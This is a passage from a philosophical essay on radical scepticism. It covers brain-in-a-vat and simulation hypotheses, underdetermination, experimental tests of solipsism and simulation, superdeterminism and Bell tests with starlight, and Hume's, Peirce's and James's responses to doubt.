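We might still have a reason to reject such a deception through inference to the best explanation, which means accepting the hypothesis that would, if true, best explain the evidence. Bertrand Russell (1912), in *The Existence of Matter*, applied it to a cat that appears in one part of a room and later in another. If the cat exists unobserved, it walked across, but if it is only a set of colours and sounds in Russell's experience, it stopped existing and reappeared elsewhere. The cat also gets hungry between meals, which is odd if it does not exist then, and a patch of colour cannot be hungry at all. Russell concluded that life could logically be a long dream, but that this hypothesis is less simple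 than a world of independent objects.

Russell's argument is a good one against a world that contains only experiences, but it has much less force against the brain-in-a-vat hypothesis. If a computer keeps a record of the simulated cat's position and appetite, that record can explain where the cat reappears and why it then acts hungry. Russell admitted that his argument was weaker than one could wish.

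Huemer argues that the brain-in-a-vat hypothesis is still a poor explanation of our experiences. He starts with a broad version, in which a computer stimulates your brain to produce experiences of *some* kind. To show how little this predicts, he programmed a computer to generate 200 images by giving each pixel in a 1,000 by 1,000 grid a random colour. All of them looked like static. Nearly all the sequences of experience a machine could produce would be just as meaningless, so if the broad hypothesis were true, the probability of having a lifetime of coherent experiences would be almost zero.

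The sceptic can reply that the scientists choose experiences for a purpose rather than at random. Huemer answers that they could have countless purposes, such as giving the brain pleasure, making it laugh or showing it the colour purple. Very few of these, he argues, would lead them to simulate an unremarkable life in the early twenty-first century. They would also need equipment that never fails and a vast program without a visible bug. Reynolds (2012) similarly wonders why alien scientists would want him to seem to see books and papers. The papers are easy to explain on the ordinary view, because he left them on his desk.

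A sceptic can build all this into the hypothesis, so that S is a vat run by perfect programmers who want exactly this simulation. S then predicts our experiences, but Huemer points out that its prior must fall correspondingly. Suppose vats of every kind have a combined prior of 0.01, and one in a million of them would produce a life like ours. If the chemist keeps the broad hypothesis, she multiplies 0.01 by a likelihood of one in a million. If she narrows it to the vats that produce such lives, she multiplies a prior of one in a hundred million by a likelihood of 1. The result is one in a hundred million either way.

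Laurence BonJour briefly defended this approach in 1985. Vogel has objected that a low prior for the vat does not help until we know the prior for the ordinary world, which might be low too. Huemer responds by comparing the two at the same level of detail. They are about equally simple in their broad forms. Both need the further assumption that there are lasting objects that obey laws, since a vat and a computer are lasting objects. With that assumption added, the ordinary view leads us to expect coherent experience, but the vat hypothesis still does not.

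The argument depends on how we assign probabilities to possibilities that nobody has counted. Huemer relies on the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to alternatives when there is no reason to favour any, but the principle can give conflicting answers. If a driver covers 100 miles in between one and two hours, the chance that she took under an hour and a half is 1/2 if all times are equally likely, but 2/3 if all speeds are. Huemer prefers the second answer because speed explains the time taken. He thinks the ordinary view is more probable whether we count possible experiences or possible scientists, but he gives no figure for the scientists.

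Bradley (2021), in *Objective Bayesianism and the Abductivist Response to Scepticism*, finds much weaker support. He makes both hypotheses entail our exact evidence, so that only their priors differ, and asks how far simplicity favours the real world. In the simplest case, nobody ever builds a realistic simulation. In the next, someone builds one, and in the one after that, its inhabitants build another inside it. The layers could continue without limit, but the probabilities must add up to 1, so Bradley argues that they should shrink as the layers increase. The world without simulations is then the most probable single option, but the others together can easily be more probable. If each case were nine-tenths as probable as the one before, the world without simulations would have a probability of only 0.1.

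Bradley's second argument is that each extra universe multiplies the details to be settled. Newton's laws either hold or do not in one universe, but two universes allow four combinations, so each combination gets a smaller share of the probability. This lowers the probability of every particular sceptical story without lowering the total for all of them. He concludes that simplicity favours the real world, but only modestly. He sets Huemer's likelihood argument aside without trying to refute it, and his two principles do not measure how much less probable a vat story becomes when it is tailored to our exact experiences.

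Vogel argues that the ordinary view is better even when the computer's data mirror it item by item, because it explains facts about space that the sceptic must leave unexplained. On the ordinary view, two billiard balls cannot occupy the same place simply because they are solid objects in space, whereas a computer could store the same coordinates for both unless some further rule prevented it. Gifford (2013), in *Skepticism and elegance*, objects that Vogel ignores the difference between having a property and appearing to have it. A ball's being round does not explain why it *looks* round until we add an account of light, eyes and brains. With that account included, the ordinary view's advantage is much less clear.

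### Whether simplicity is a guide to truth

All these replies assume that a simpler or more explanatory hypothesis is more likely to be true. The philosopher of science Bas van Fraassen denies that we are entitled to assume this. He holds that we value simplicity and explanatory power because of our own interests, and that wanting a question answered is no reason to believe a theory that answers it.

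Beebe (2017) replies in *Does Skepticism Presuppose Explanationism?* that the sceptic also relies on explanation. Dretske's zoo visitor does not worry that her zebra is a lion or an ordinary mule, but she may worry that it is a disguised mule, because that would explain what she sees. Beebe concludes that sceptical hypotheses get their force from explaining our evidence, so the sceptic cannot treat explanatory merit as a mere convenience. Beebe is right about how these hypotheses work, but a sceptic could accept the point only for the sake of argument, and it does not show how much more probable the better of two explanations is.

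Scientists cannot easily give up simplicity either. Infinitely many curves pass through any finite set of data points. When a chemist plots boiling point against pressure, she draws a smooth line rather than one of the irregular curves that fit just as well. If simplicity has nothing to do with truth, she has no reason to trust that line between the points she measured, whether or not she is a brain in a vat. A matched S copies her preference for smooth lines along with everything else, so van Fraassen's objection threatens her forecasts far more than S does. Van Fraassen is willing to risk believing everything a theory implies about observable things, including those not yet observed, but sees no need to believe more.

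The wild curves can fit the data without being as well supported as the smooth one. Laudan (1990), in *Demystifying Underdetermination*, accepts that any finite body of evidence follows from indefinitely many incompatible theories, but complains that people treat every logically possible theory as reasonable. Worrall (2009), in *Underdetermination, realism and empirical equivalence*, likewise argues that a rival theory can always be made to fit the data without gaining equal support from them.

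### Rival theories and theories nobody has thought of

Some philosophers of science have claimed that every theory has an empirical equivalent, a rival that makes the same predictions about what we can observe. André Kukla offered ways to construct one for any theory T. One rival is that everything T implies about observations is true but T itself is false. Another is that the world obeys T while anyone is watching and obeys something else the rest of the time. A third is that powerful beings manipulate our experience so that T appears to be true.

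Kyle Stanford (2001), in *Refusing the Devil's Bargain*, argues that such recipes merely replace a problem about science with "familiar philosophical chestnuts". The powerful beings play the same role as Descartes's demon. They cast as much doubt on the belief that there is milk in the fridge as on any belief about quarks, so they reveal no special weakness in scientific theories.

Other recipes begin with a particular theory. Newton realised that his laws predict the same observations whether the whole universe is at rest or moving at a constant speed in some direction, which gives infinitely many rivals that nobody can tell apart. *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, reports Kyle Stanford's advice to drop any claim about the speed of the universe, because the theory itself implies that we could have no evidence about it and almost everything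 else a Newtonian believed would be unaffected. *The Identical Rivals Response to Underdetermination* (Frost-Arnold and Magnus, 2010) examines a different response, that two such rivals are really one theory in different words. Chalmers takes a similar view of much of what we believe about tables and their counterparts in a simulation.

Larry Laudan and Jarrett Leplin argued in 1991 that empirical equivalence is less common and less important than philosophers assume. New instruments change what we can observe, and the background assumptions we need to derive predictions change too. Later evidence may therefore distinguish two theories that nobody can tell apart today. Even if it never does, one theory may have better support. Suppose two formulas predict the same boiling points for ethanol on a mountain, but only one follows from a general theory that has also proved right about water and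 ether. The successes with water and ether support that formula and not its rival.

These are good reasons for a chemist not to despair over two similar theories, but neither helps against a matched deception. The deceiver has made it agree with the readings of every future instrument and has copied the links between theories. The counterpart formula for ethanol follows from a counterpart general theory, with simulated water and ether to support it.

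Physics has some serious examples of equivalence. The philosopher John Earman points out that replacing Newton's gravitational field with curvature in spacetime gives the same predictions. He also notes that general relativity allows universes with different overall shapes that even an observer who lived for ever could not distinguish. But the convincing cases all come from highly mathematical physics, and most philosophers of science doubt that they tell us much about biology or chemistry. Philip Kitcher thinks anyone who wants to shake our confidence in a theory should produce a rival, so that we can see whether it is serious.

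Kyle Stanford thinks scientists should worry about rival theories nobody has thought of yet. The evidence for Aristotle's account of motion also fitted Descartes's, and the evidence for Descartes's also fitted Newton's, but in each case the later theory did not yet exist. He argues that this has happened repeatedly in nearly every field, so it is probably true of current science too. Unlike the demon hypothesis, these rivals make different predictions from current theories, so the evidence fails to distinguish them only for now. By the time it does, though, there may be another such rival that fits the evidence.

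Nineteenth-century optics provides an example. Light should travel faster in water than in air if it consists of particles, as Newton had supposed, but slower if it consists of waves in a medium. Léon Foucault showed that it travels slower in water. The physicist Pierre Duhem warned that this did not prove the wave theory, because light might be something else that nobody had imagined. Quantum theory later described light in a way that neither side had considered.

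The chemist's experiment shows how this differs from radical doubt. Suppose there is a third theory of her reaction, T3, which nobody has thought of. If T3 deserved a prior of 0.25 and gave her result a likelihood of 0.9, then T1 and T2 should have started at 0.375 each, and T1's probability should now be 0.5 instead of 0.8. The matched deception did not change that 0.8. She can't do this calculation because she doesn't know what T3 is, but she can reserve some credence for theories she has missed and test her catalyst under conditions where an unexpected result would point to one.

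It is hard to say how much credence to hold back. Kyle Stanford concedes that history provides only fallible evidence, and his best examples are sweeping theories about matter and motion. The claim that a certain catalyst speeds up a reaction is much more modest. A chemist can reasonably think this claim is more likely to survive a revolution in physics than the current explanation of *why* the catalyst works.

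## Sceptical hypotheses that have been put to experimental test

Some strange views of the world can be tested because, unlike a matched deception, they predict things that the ordinary view does not. Two philosophers have tested solipsism with a spreadsheet and a chessboard, and physicists have worked out what traces a simulation might leave in cosmic rays. Physicists have also used starlight to test a different worry, that some event long ago might have coordinated experimenters' choices with what they measure.

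### Testing solipsism from the inside

In *Experimental Evidence for the Existence of an External World*, Schwitzgebel and Moore (2015) tested the narrowest form of solipsism, which holds that there are no bodies, no other people, and not even an unconscious part of one's own mind. Eric Schwitzgebel played the solipsist, and his graduate student Alan Moore played the apparent other person.

In his experiments, Schwitzgebel allowed himself knowledge of his own experience, the concepts he happened to have, ordinary scientific reasoning, and memory only as far back as the start of the experiments. He couldn't assume that yesterday had happened, so he ran all the tests in one sitting.

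To find evidence against solipsism, Schwitzgebel needed to show that something could calculate, remember or plan better than his conscious mind. It wasn't enough that he willed himself to draw the queen of clubs from a pack of cards and got the ten of diamonds. A solipsist need not claim to control his experience, and Schwitzgebel has just as little control over the colours he sees with his eyes shut.

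In the first test, the experimenter used an Excel spreadsheet that he had programmed (or seemed to remember programming) to generate numbers between 1000 and 4000 that were not divisible by 2, 3 or 5, and to label each one prime or nonprime. He took twenty numbers, spent about two seconds guessing at each, looked at the labels, and then worked out the answers by hand. He reasoned that if nothing existed except his conscious experience, the labels should be no more accurate than his guesses, because nothing else could have done the arithmetic. His guesses were right for 11 of the 20 numbers, and the labels were right for 19. When he repeated the test with Roman numerals, the scores were 13 and 19. If guesses and labels were equally accurate, a gap that large would arise by chance less than once in a hundred trials in the first version, and about four times in a hundred in the second.

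When Schwitzgebel later checked his notes, he found that he had made a slip in long division in one version and misconverted a Roman numeral in the other, so the spreadsheet had been right all forty times. This helps his case, since the labels were correct even where his conscious arithmetic was wrong.

The next experiment tested Schwitzgebel's memory. Moore read out twenty three-digit numbers, twice. Schwitzgebel recalled 7 of them, and picked out 14 when Moore mixed them with twenty new ones. With twenty groups of three letters and a two-minute delay, he recalled 8 and recognised 18. Moore then showed him lists that Moore said were the originals. If solipsism were true, nothing could have preserved the items Schwitzgebel had forgotten, so apart from luck, the lists he was shown should match the original ones only where he remembered them.

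Schwitzgebel couldn't compare a list with items he had forgotten, so Moore had built each list by a rule, which he now revealed. The numbers came from the decimal expansion of 1 divided by 2012. The letters were every other letter of the best-known lines of Martin Luther King's "I Have a Dream" speech, starting IAE, DEM. Schwitzgebel checked by hand that both lists followed their rules. The items he had remembered fitted too, and he put the odds of at least seven fitting by luck at about one in a million, even if Moore could have chosen from a billion simple rules. So the original lists had almost certainly followed the same rules, even in the parts he had forgotten.

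Finally, Schwitzgebel and Moore played twenty games of chess at about five seconds a move. If solipsism is true, nothing in the universe plays chess better than Schwitzgebel, so he should win about half the games that have a winner. He tried hard and lost 17, with one stalemate. In a footnote, Moore joked that he agreed that he exists but wondered whether Schwitzgebel does. This is a real limit on the chess test, since someone who keeps winning can't use the argument.

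### Can the solipsist explain the results?

A solipsist can reply that experience has laws of its own, some of which are easy to grant. For example, when Schwitzgebel seems to move his eyes to the left, the scene seems to shift to the right, and a solipsist can treat that as a basic regularity that has no further explanation. Perhaps it is also a basic law that the word "prime" appears next to prime numbers.

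Schwitzgebel finds this strained. The primes 1867 and 3023 look no more alike than 1867 and 1387, which is 19 times 73, and the law would have to cover Roman numerals as well. To explain the memory tests, the solipsist needs a law by which forgotten sounds cause matching sights several minutes later. Or he could suppose that Schwitzgebel made up the rules at the end and that they caused the sounds at the beginning, backward in time.

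If the labels were no better than coin tosses, the probability of twenty correct ones would be about one in a million, while on the ordinary view it is close to 1. The solipsist can add a law that makes the labels come out right, but he has to consider how probable he would have thought that law before he saw the results. If he would have given it one chance in a thousand, the results are still about a thousand times less likely on solipsism than on the ordinary view.

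That figure is only an illustration, and a solipsist could insist that he expected such laws all along, since nobody knows what laws a universe made only of experience would have. Schwitzgebel made the prediction on the solipsist's behalf, and he admits he is biased against solipsism. But a solipsist who maintains that experience will always go exactly as if there were an outside world has turned solipsism into another matched hypothesis.

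The tests show very little about what the outside thing is. Schwitzgebel and Moore accept that it could be something material or divine, a demon, or an unconscious part of Schwitzgebel himself. Any of these would refute solipsism as they define it. A brain in a vat would also lose at chess if its computer played well. The tests are therefore good evidence against solipsism, an extreme sceptical hypothesis, but they provide no evidence against the more popular hypotheses that include a deceiver.

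### The simulation argument and the lattice test

Another hypothesis that people have tried to test is that we live in a computer simulation. Bostrom (2003), in *Are you living in a computer simulation?*, argued that at least one of three claims is true:

1. Humanity will very probably die out before it reaches a "posthuman" stage, with vastly greater technology than ours.
2. Posthuman civilisations are extremely unlikely to run many simulations of their own history.
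3. We are almost certainly living in a simulation.

The idea is that if civilisations survive and run many such simulations, simulated people with experiences like ours will far outnumber unsimulated ones. None of them can tell which they are, so each should expect to be simulated. This leaves open how confident we should be in the third claim.

Bostrom (2025), in *The Simulation Argument FAQ*, denies that his argument is a version of Descartes's demon. He starts by trusting present-day science, including what it implies about the limits of computers, and tries to show that it has a surprising consequence. He also thinks the simulation hypothesis is testable in principle, because the simulators could make a window pop up in front of us announcing that we are in a simulation. Physicists have looked for subtler evidence of a simulation.

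Physicists already simulate how the strong nuclear force behaves by replacing continuous space and time with a grid of points, in a volume not much larger than an atomic nucleus. In *Constraints on the Universe as a Numerical Simulation*, Beane, Davoudi and Savage (2012) asked what we would see if someone had simulated our whole universe in the same way, on a cubic grid and with the methods that need the least computation.

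A grid limits how much energy a particle can have, and the finer the grid, the higher the limit. Cosmic rays are the most energetic particles we know of, and their numbers fall off steeply at very high energies. Physicists already have an explanation for this drop, which is that protons above a certain energy collide with photons left over from the Big Bang and lose energy on their way to us. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026), a review of possible signs of alien technology, puts this cutoff at about 5 × 10¹⁹ electronvolts. Beane and colleagues give a figure about ten times higher, but the difference matters little for a rough bound. For cosmic rays to reach such energies, the grid points must be no more than about 10⁻²⁷ metres apart, roughly a trillionth of the width of a proton.

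If the spacing were close to that maximum, the directions of the most energetic cosmic rays would also have the symmetry of a cube, because a particle moving along one of the grid's axes would behave differently from one moving diagonally. If the grid were much finer, the ordinary collisions would remove the fastest protons first and hide this pattern. *The Search for Technosignatures* still lists the pattern as something to look for. Finding it would be a major discovery, but it would not prove that anybody had built the grid, because space itself might be grainy.

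Not finding it would rule out even less, because the test applies only to simulations that use a fairly coarse grid across all of space. Beane and colleagues concede that all but the earliest simulators would probably use improved methods, which would hide most of the effects the team considered. They still hope that we could detect a simulation in principle, because simulators with finite resources could not make the grid spacing zero. But this assumes that the physics of the simulators' universe doesn't allow computers that handle continuous quantities exactly. Such computers would not need a grid. Bostrom thinks a uniform grid would be absurdly wasteful, and expects simulators to generate convincing impressions for the people inside instead.

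### The energy bill

Vazza (2025), in *Astrophysical constraints on the simulation hypothesis for this Universe*, calculated how much energy a simulation would need in three cases. He combined a limit on how much information a region of space can hold with the minimum energy thermodynamics requires to erase one bit.

| Simulation | Information (bits) | Energy to begin (ergs) | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
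| Visible universe, in full detail | 3.5 × 10¹²⁴ | 9 × 10¹⁰⁸ | Over 10³⁰ times the energy in the visible universe |
| Earth, in full detail | 9.8 × 10⁷⁴ | About 3 × 10⁵⁹ | The whole mass of a cluster of stars, turned into energy |
| Earth, in coarse detail | 1.7 × 10⁵¹ | 4 × 10³⁵ | The Sun's output for two minutes |

The cost of a fully detailed Earth recurs at every step of the simulation. The coarse version looks affordable. Vazza set its resolution by the most energetic neutrinos that physicists have detected, since these can pass right through the planet and a coarser simulation could not carry them. The trouble is speed. Even if the simulators used a black hole as their computer, which is about as fast as physics allows, Vazza calculates that one second on Earth would take them between 4 × 10¹³ and 3 × 10¹⁵ seconds. That is somewhere between one million and a hundred million years. (He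 gives the lower figure as 14 million years, which seems to be a slip.)

The people inside would not notice the delay, so slowness alone does not rule out that we are in such a simulation. But at the faster of those rates, a computer running since the Big Bang would have simulated about three hours by now.

These results apply only to simulators who live under our laws of physics and compute at least a whole planet down to the scale of neutrinos. Vazza also generated a million imaginary universes with different values for constants such as the speed of light and the strength of gravity, and found that some of them could run the coarse simulation of Earth in reasonable time and with reasonable resources. If the simulators' laws differ altogether, he thinks we cannot even guess what they could simulate, just as a conscious creature inside the video game Pac-Man would never work out that the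 real world has gravity or a third dimension.

Bostrom rejects the other restriction. He had already said in 2003 that a simulation need not include the inside of the Earth, only enough detail to keep its inhabitants from noticing anything odd. *Physicists Keep Refuting the Wrong Simulation Hypothesis*, an online reply to Vazza, makes the same objection at length. According to the reply, Vazza briefly considers a simulation of experience alone, but merely asserts that the resources required would soon grow once people inside began doing physics.

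Vazza has not ruled this version out, as the reply says. But Bostrom allowed an exception for cases where people deliberately harness unseen microscopic processes and check the results independently, and much of modern science does this. Nobody has calculated what resources it would take to keep every laboratory's results consistent with every other's. Bostrom answers that superintelligent simulators could patch any inconsistency, if necessary by editing the brains of those who had noticed it. They may be able to, but the simulation would then be a matched deception, which physicists could not test.

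### Whether a computer could run the laws of physics

Faizal, Krauss and colleagues (2025), in *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything*, claim to show that simulating our universe is logically impossible. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. A purely computational theory of everything would be a formal system, with a finite list of axioms and mechanical rules for drawing conclusions from them.
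2. Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent system of this kind that includes arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable.
3. Some of these unprovable truths are physical facts, perhaps including the detailed states of black holes.
4. So nature must contain something that no algorithm can reproduce.
5. A simulation is an algorithm, so the universe is not a simulation.

Redden (2025), in *Provability vs. Execution*, objects that a process can be run even if some facts about it can't be proved. He uses the Game of Life, a grid of squares that switch on and off according to a few simple rules. No method can determine, for every starting pattern, whether it will stabilise. Yet any laptop can run the game step by step, because working out the next step doesn't require answering that question. Redden concludes that undecidability would block a simulation only if getting from one moment to the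 next in nature required solving undecidable problems, and nobody has evidence that it does.

This seems to me decisive as a reply to the step from unprovable truths to a non-algorithmic nature.

Faizal and colleagues assume that nature itself contains a source of non-algorithmic truth, which is close to assuming their conclusion. Even if they are right about nature, their argument rules out only simulations that reproduce all of physics on a conventional computer. A simulation could instead reproduce only what people have measured, since all those measurements would fit into a finite list of numbers, and an ordinary program can print any finite list. Simulators whose own universe contains processes that no algorithm can reproduce might also build their computer out of those processes.

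Philosophers have also questioned whether anyone should run a decisive test. Preston Greene argues that if we found proof that we were in a simulation, our history would stop resembling that of an unsimulated civilisation, and simulators who wanted to study such civilisations might switch us off. Bostrom agrees that we should probably not run such a test, though he doubts we could design one. A physicist who found this convincing would have a reason not to run an experiment, but that reason depends on a guess about what the simulators want.

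### When the choice of experiment is in doubt

Superdeterminism is a doubt about experiments rather than perception. It arises from Bell tests, named after the physicist John Bell. In a typical test, a source sends a pair of photons to two distant detectors. At each detector, the experimenter picks one of two settings and gets one of two results, scored as +1 or −1.

Suppose that each photon leaves the source with a fixed answer for each setting, and that nothing done at one detector affects the other. Call the left-hand photon's answers A and A′ and the right-hand photon's B and B′. Then:

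AB + AB′ + A′B − A′B′ = A(B + B′) + A′(B − B′)

B and B′ are either equal or opposite, so one of the brackets on the right is zero and the other is 2 or −2. The total is therefore 2 or −2 for every pair of photons, and its average over many pairs cannot be more than 2. Quantum mechanics predicts averages of up to about 2.83, and experiments have repeatedly measured averages above 2.

Most physicists conclude that the photons did not carry fixed answers, or that distant events can influence each other. But the argument has a gap, because nobody can measure both A and A′ on the same photon. Experimenters instead measure AB on some pairs, AB′ on others, and so on, and then combine the averages. This works only if the pairs measured at each combination of settings are a fair sample of all the pairs. Superdeterminists deny that they are. They hold that the settings and the photons' hidden properties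 share a common cause, so that certain kinds of pair tend to be measured at certain settings.

In 1976, the physicists Abner Shimony, Michael Horne and John Clauser admitted that whenever experimenters choose something at random, nobody can rule out that a past event secretly fixed their choices. But they thought that anyone who took this possibility seriously would have to throw out experimental results in general. For example, a chemist might toss a coin to decide which flasks get a catalyst. If some hidden cause makes the coin land heads for just those flasks that were going to react quickly anyway, she learns nothing about the catalyst from her results. The same goes for a drug trial in which the patients who were about to recover always end up with the drug.

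Experimenters can at least limit how recently a common cause could have influenced both the detector settings and the particles in a Bell test. In 2017, Johannes Handsteiner and colleagues ran such a test in Vienna, using starlight to determine the settings. Each detector had a telescope trained on a different star, and its setting depended on whether the incoming light was redder or bluer than a fixed threshold. The results exceeded Bell's limit by more than 7 standard deviations with one pair of stars and by nearly 12 with another. The light had left the stars at least about 600 years earlier, so a common cause that worked by fixing its colour must have acted before then.

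Dominik Rauch and colleagues went much further in 2018, using two large telescopes on La Palma. They used light from two quasars, the extremely bright centres of distant galaxies. The light had travelled for about 7.8 billion years from one and about 12.2 billion years from the other. The results exceeded the limit by 9.3 standard deviations. The team calculated that this excludes a common cause from 96 per cent of the region of space and time that could have influenced the experiment since the Big Bang.

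Both teams had to assume that nothing had tampered with the colours on the way, and that the photons they detected were representative of those they missed. They also could not exclude a cause in the remaining 4 per cent, near the beginning of the universe. If such a cause arranged everything since, it could account for any result.

The doubt here concerns whether experimental choices are independent of what the experimenters measure, not perception. A superdeterminist can be as sure as anyone that photons, quasars and other people exist. Nobody suspected the physicists of misreading their detectors, and they had to trust their telescopes to run the test.

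Sabine Hossenfelder and Tim Palmer defend superdeterminism in *Rethinking Superdeterminism* (2020). They reply to Shimony, Horne and Clauser that scientists have good evidence for independence in drug trials and other experiments on large objects, where assuming it has worked very well. They argue that this does not show that independence holds for the hidden properties of single quantum particles, since the oddities of quantum mechanics do not show up in patients either. They also doubt that quasar light settles the matter. In their view, the detector's setting when the photon arrives is what matters, not how the experimenter chose it, and the correlation may come from a law of nature rather than from an ancient event that fixed the choice.

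This is a fair answer to the charge that superdeterminism would destroy science, but only if its defenders can say where independence fails and why it holds everywhere else. That requires a worked-out theory, and Hossenfelder and Palmer acknowledge that they do not yet have a generally applicable one. They suggest an experiment in which physicists would measure the same kind of quantum state repeatedly in quick succession, with equipment as small and cold as possible, so that its hidden details change very little between measurements. The results should still vary at random according to standard quantum mechanics, but they should begin to repeat if Hossenfelder and Palmer are right.

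## The pragmatist case that doubt needs a reason

In *Conclusion of this book*, the chapter that closes the first book of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), the Scottish philosopher David Hume says his own arguments had unsettled him so badly that he was ready to reject all belief and could not see any opinion as more likely than another. He recovered by having dinner, playing backgammon and talking with friends, not by reasoning further. After three or four hours, his speculations seemed so cold and strained that he had no heart to go back to them.

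In *Of the Academical or Sceptical Philosophy* (1748), Hume argued that whether external objects cause our perceptions is a question of fact, which only experience could settle. But the mind has access only to perceptions, so nobody can ever observe their connection to objects. Descartes's attempt to reason his way out of doubt fails too, because anyone who doubted all his faculties would have to rely on them to do so. Hume thought such a doubt would be incurable, but that nobody could hold it, at least not for long, and that a sceptic's doubts "vanish like smoke" once he leaves his study. He did not think that returning to ordinary pursuits, such as backgammon, refuted the sceptic's arguments.

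Hume kept a milder doubt, which he called mitigated scepticism. It involves keeping to subjects that suit our limited faculties and bringing some caution and modesty to every inquiry, which he thought people might learn from a brief exposure to radical doubt. He asked how we could ever satisfy ourselves about the origin of worlds if we cannot say why we believe, after a thousand experiments, that a stone will fall.

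A chemist can learn caution from a faulty thermometer without imagining a demon that deceives her. Hume remarked that familiar illusions, such as the oar that looks crooked in water, show only that we must correct our senses by allowing for the medium, the distance and the state of the eye. He also advised against inquiring into subjects as remote as the origin of worlds. Following that advice would have made a real difference to science, and physicists were right to ignore it. They now study the early universe through photons left over from the Big Bang. Hume could not have learned from a general doubt about human faculties where they would fail, because that doubt applies equally to falling stones and the origin of worlds.

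### Peirce's objections to Descartes

Hume thought radical doubt was real but brief, while Charles Sanders Peirce, the American founder of pragmatism, denied that it was doubt at all. Peirce was a scientist who spent years on pendulum measurements and later ran an experiment on perception with the psychologist Joseph Jastrow. He argued in *Some Consequences of Four Incapacities* (1868) that philosophers should give up Descartes's method and imitate the successful sciences.

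Peirce first denies that anyone can begin with complete doubt. We begin with all the beliefs we already have, and we can't drop them by adopting a rule, because it does not occur to us that anyone could question them. A person who claims to have given them up still holds them, and will not be satisfied until he has formally recovered every one. Peirce compares him to a traveller who goes to Constantinople by way of the North Pole.

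Peirce says that when people come to doubt what they used to believe, they have a positive reason. The chemist had one when the boiling point she measured for ethanol disagreed with the published tables. The mere possibility of a demon would have given her no reason to suspect the thermometer rather than the tables.

Peirce then turns to Descartes's test of certainty, which he sums up as the rule that whatever I am clearly convinced of is true. He objects that someone who was really convinced would not need a test. A worse problem, he thinks, is that the rule makes each individual the judge of truth, so metaphysicians are all certain and agree about almost nothing. Scientists treat a new theory as provisional until they agree about it. Once they agree, nobody is left who doubts it, so there is no point in asking whether it is certain. Peirce adds that if careful and open-minded colleagues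 reject a theory, its author should start to doubt it too.

Agreement is weaker evidence than this suggests. Floridi (1997), in *The Importance of Being Earnest*, objects that all inquirers could agree indefinitely on a set of scientific statements and still be wrong. Sincere disagreement does show that more work remains. Appealing to agreement also won't persuade a solipsist, who does not accept that other inquirers exist.

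Peirce's last piece of advice is to rely on many arguments of different kinds. He compares good reasoning to a cable of many slender fibres rather than a chain, which fails at its weakest link. A chain of three inferences, each 90 per cent reliable, holds about 73 per cent of the time. Three checks on a thermometer, each with a one-in-ten chance of missing a fault, will all miss it only once in a thousand times if they fail independently. Combining checks in this way protects very well against local error, but not against a deception that fools every check in a matching way.

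A sceptic can accept nearly all of this. The arguments from closure and underdetermination don't require anyone to *feel* a doubt. If they are sound, the chemist's beliefs lack support however firmly she holds them. Peirce shows that Descartes gave bad advice about how to begin an inquiry, but that doesn't refute the sceptic's conclusion that such beliefs lack support.

### From doubt to settled belief

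In "The Fixation of Belief" (1877, reprinted in *Chance, Love, and Logic*, 1923), Peirce describes belief as a calm state that gives us habits to guide what we do, and doubt as an irritation that we struggle to get rid of. He calls this struggle inquiry. It starts with a real doubt and stops when the doubt stops, so its only aim is to settle opinion. Merely putting a question mark after a sentence does not start an inquiry. An inquirer needs only premises that nobody actually doubts, even if someone could doubt them.

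Peirce compares four ways to settle opinion. A person can cling to his existing opinions, as a friend once urged Peirce to do by begging him not to read a newspaper that might change his mind about free trade. This fails when he notices that other people, whose opinions seem as good as his own, disagree. A state can impose beliefs by force, but some of its subjects will notice that people in other countries and other centuries believed something else. Philosophers can adopt whatever seems agreeable to reason, but then opinions change like fashions. The method of science instead settles opinion by something outside our thinking. It assumes that real things exist, that they affect our senses in regular ways, and that anyone who gathers enough experience and reasons well enough will reach the same conclusion about them.

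Peirce expects to be asked how he knows there are real things. He replies that practising the scientific method has never made him doubt it, whereas practising the other methods of settling belief does lead to doubts about them. He also argues that anyone troubled by two conflicting opinions already supposes that there is something for them to be right or wrong about. He adds that everybody uses the scientific method on some questions, and that it has had great success in settling disputes. He invites anyone who still has a living doubt to consider it.

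None of this would trouble a sceptic, because science would work just as smoothly, and settle as many disputes, in a matched deception. The remark about conflicting opinions shows that people assume a real world, but the sceptic never denied that they do. Peirce was not trying to refute the sceptic, though. Floridi quotes Peirce as admitting that no argument could legitimately be used against an absolute sceptic, and Peirce also thought that no such sceptics existed.

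The history of the atom shows how a living doubt can help science. Penelope Maddy recounts in *Second Philosophy* that many nineteenth-century chemists had good reasons to hesitate about atoms. Nobody had seen one, and for a time chemists had serious trouble working out atomic weights. A leading textbook of 1904 still warned readers not to confuse the useful picture with reality. The next year, Einstein calculated how far small particles suspended in a liquid should move if the liquid consisted of molecules. Jean Perrin then made tiny particles of uniform size and weight and studied how their jostling in a liquid balanced against gravity. The doubters had asked for evidence that someone could in principle provide, and Perrin provided it. A sceptic who also doubted the liquid and the microscope could not have asked for any such evidence.

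Peirce wants scientists to treat every belief as open to correction but not to doubt without a real reason, and these demands seem to conflict. Boyd's *Levi's Challenge and Peirce's Theory/Practice Distinction* discusses the philosopher Isaac Levi's version of this problem. We know enough about coins to rule out, as a serious possibility, that a tossed coin will fly off towards Alpha Centauri. But if nothing is ever certain, it seems that every logical possibility should remain a serious one. Levi took Peirce to have a stricter standard for science than for practical life. Boyd, following Elizabeth Cooke, objects that scientists would then have to entertain the same doubts that Peirce mocked in Descartes as "paper" doubts.

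Boyd prefers a reading on which Peirce has a single standard for all inquiry. A simpler point also eases the tension. Peirce asks the scientist to be ready to dump her beliefs when experience goes against them, and she can be ready without doubting any of them beforehand. A chemist who has no doubt today about the boiling point of ethanol is still open-minded about it if she would give up the figure once enough good laboratories reported another.

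### James on risk and Dewey on spectators

William James, Peirce's friend, who made pragmatism famous, pointed out in "The Will to Believe" (1897) that believing truths and avoiding errors are separate aims. Someone who suspends judgement about everything avoids all false beliefs but also misses every truth, and James saw no reason why avoiding error should always come first. If a sceptic asks how we know that our minds can reach the truth at all, James admitted that we have no logical answer and are going ahead on trust, which the sceptic is unwilling to do.

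James thought people could go beyond the evidence when they had to choose, the choice was important to them, and the evidence could not settle it. He did not offer scientists this freedom with ordinary research questions. A chemist with two theories of a catalyst can usually wait and run another experiment, and James thought scientists should wait in such cases.

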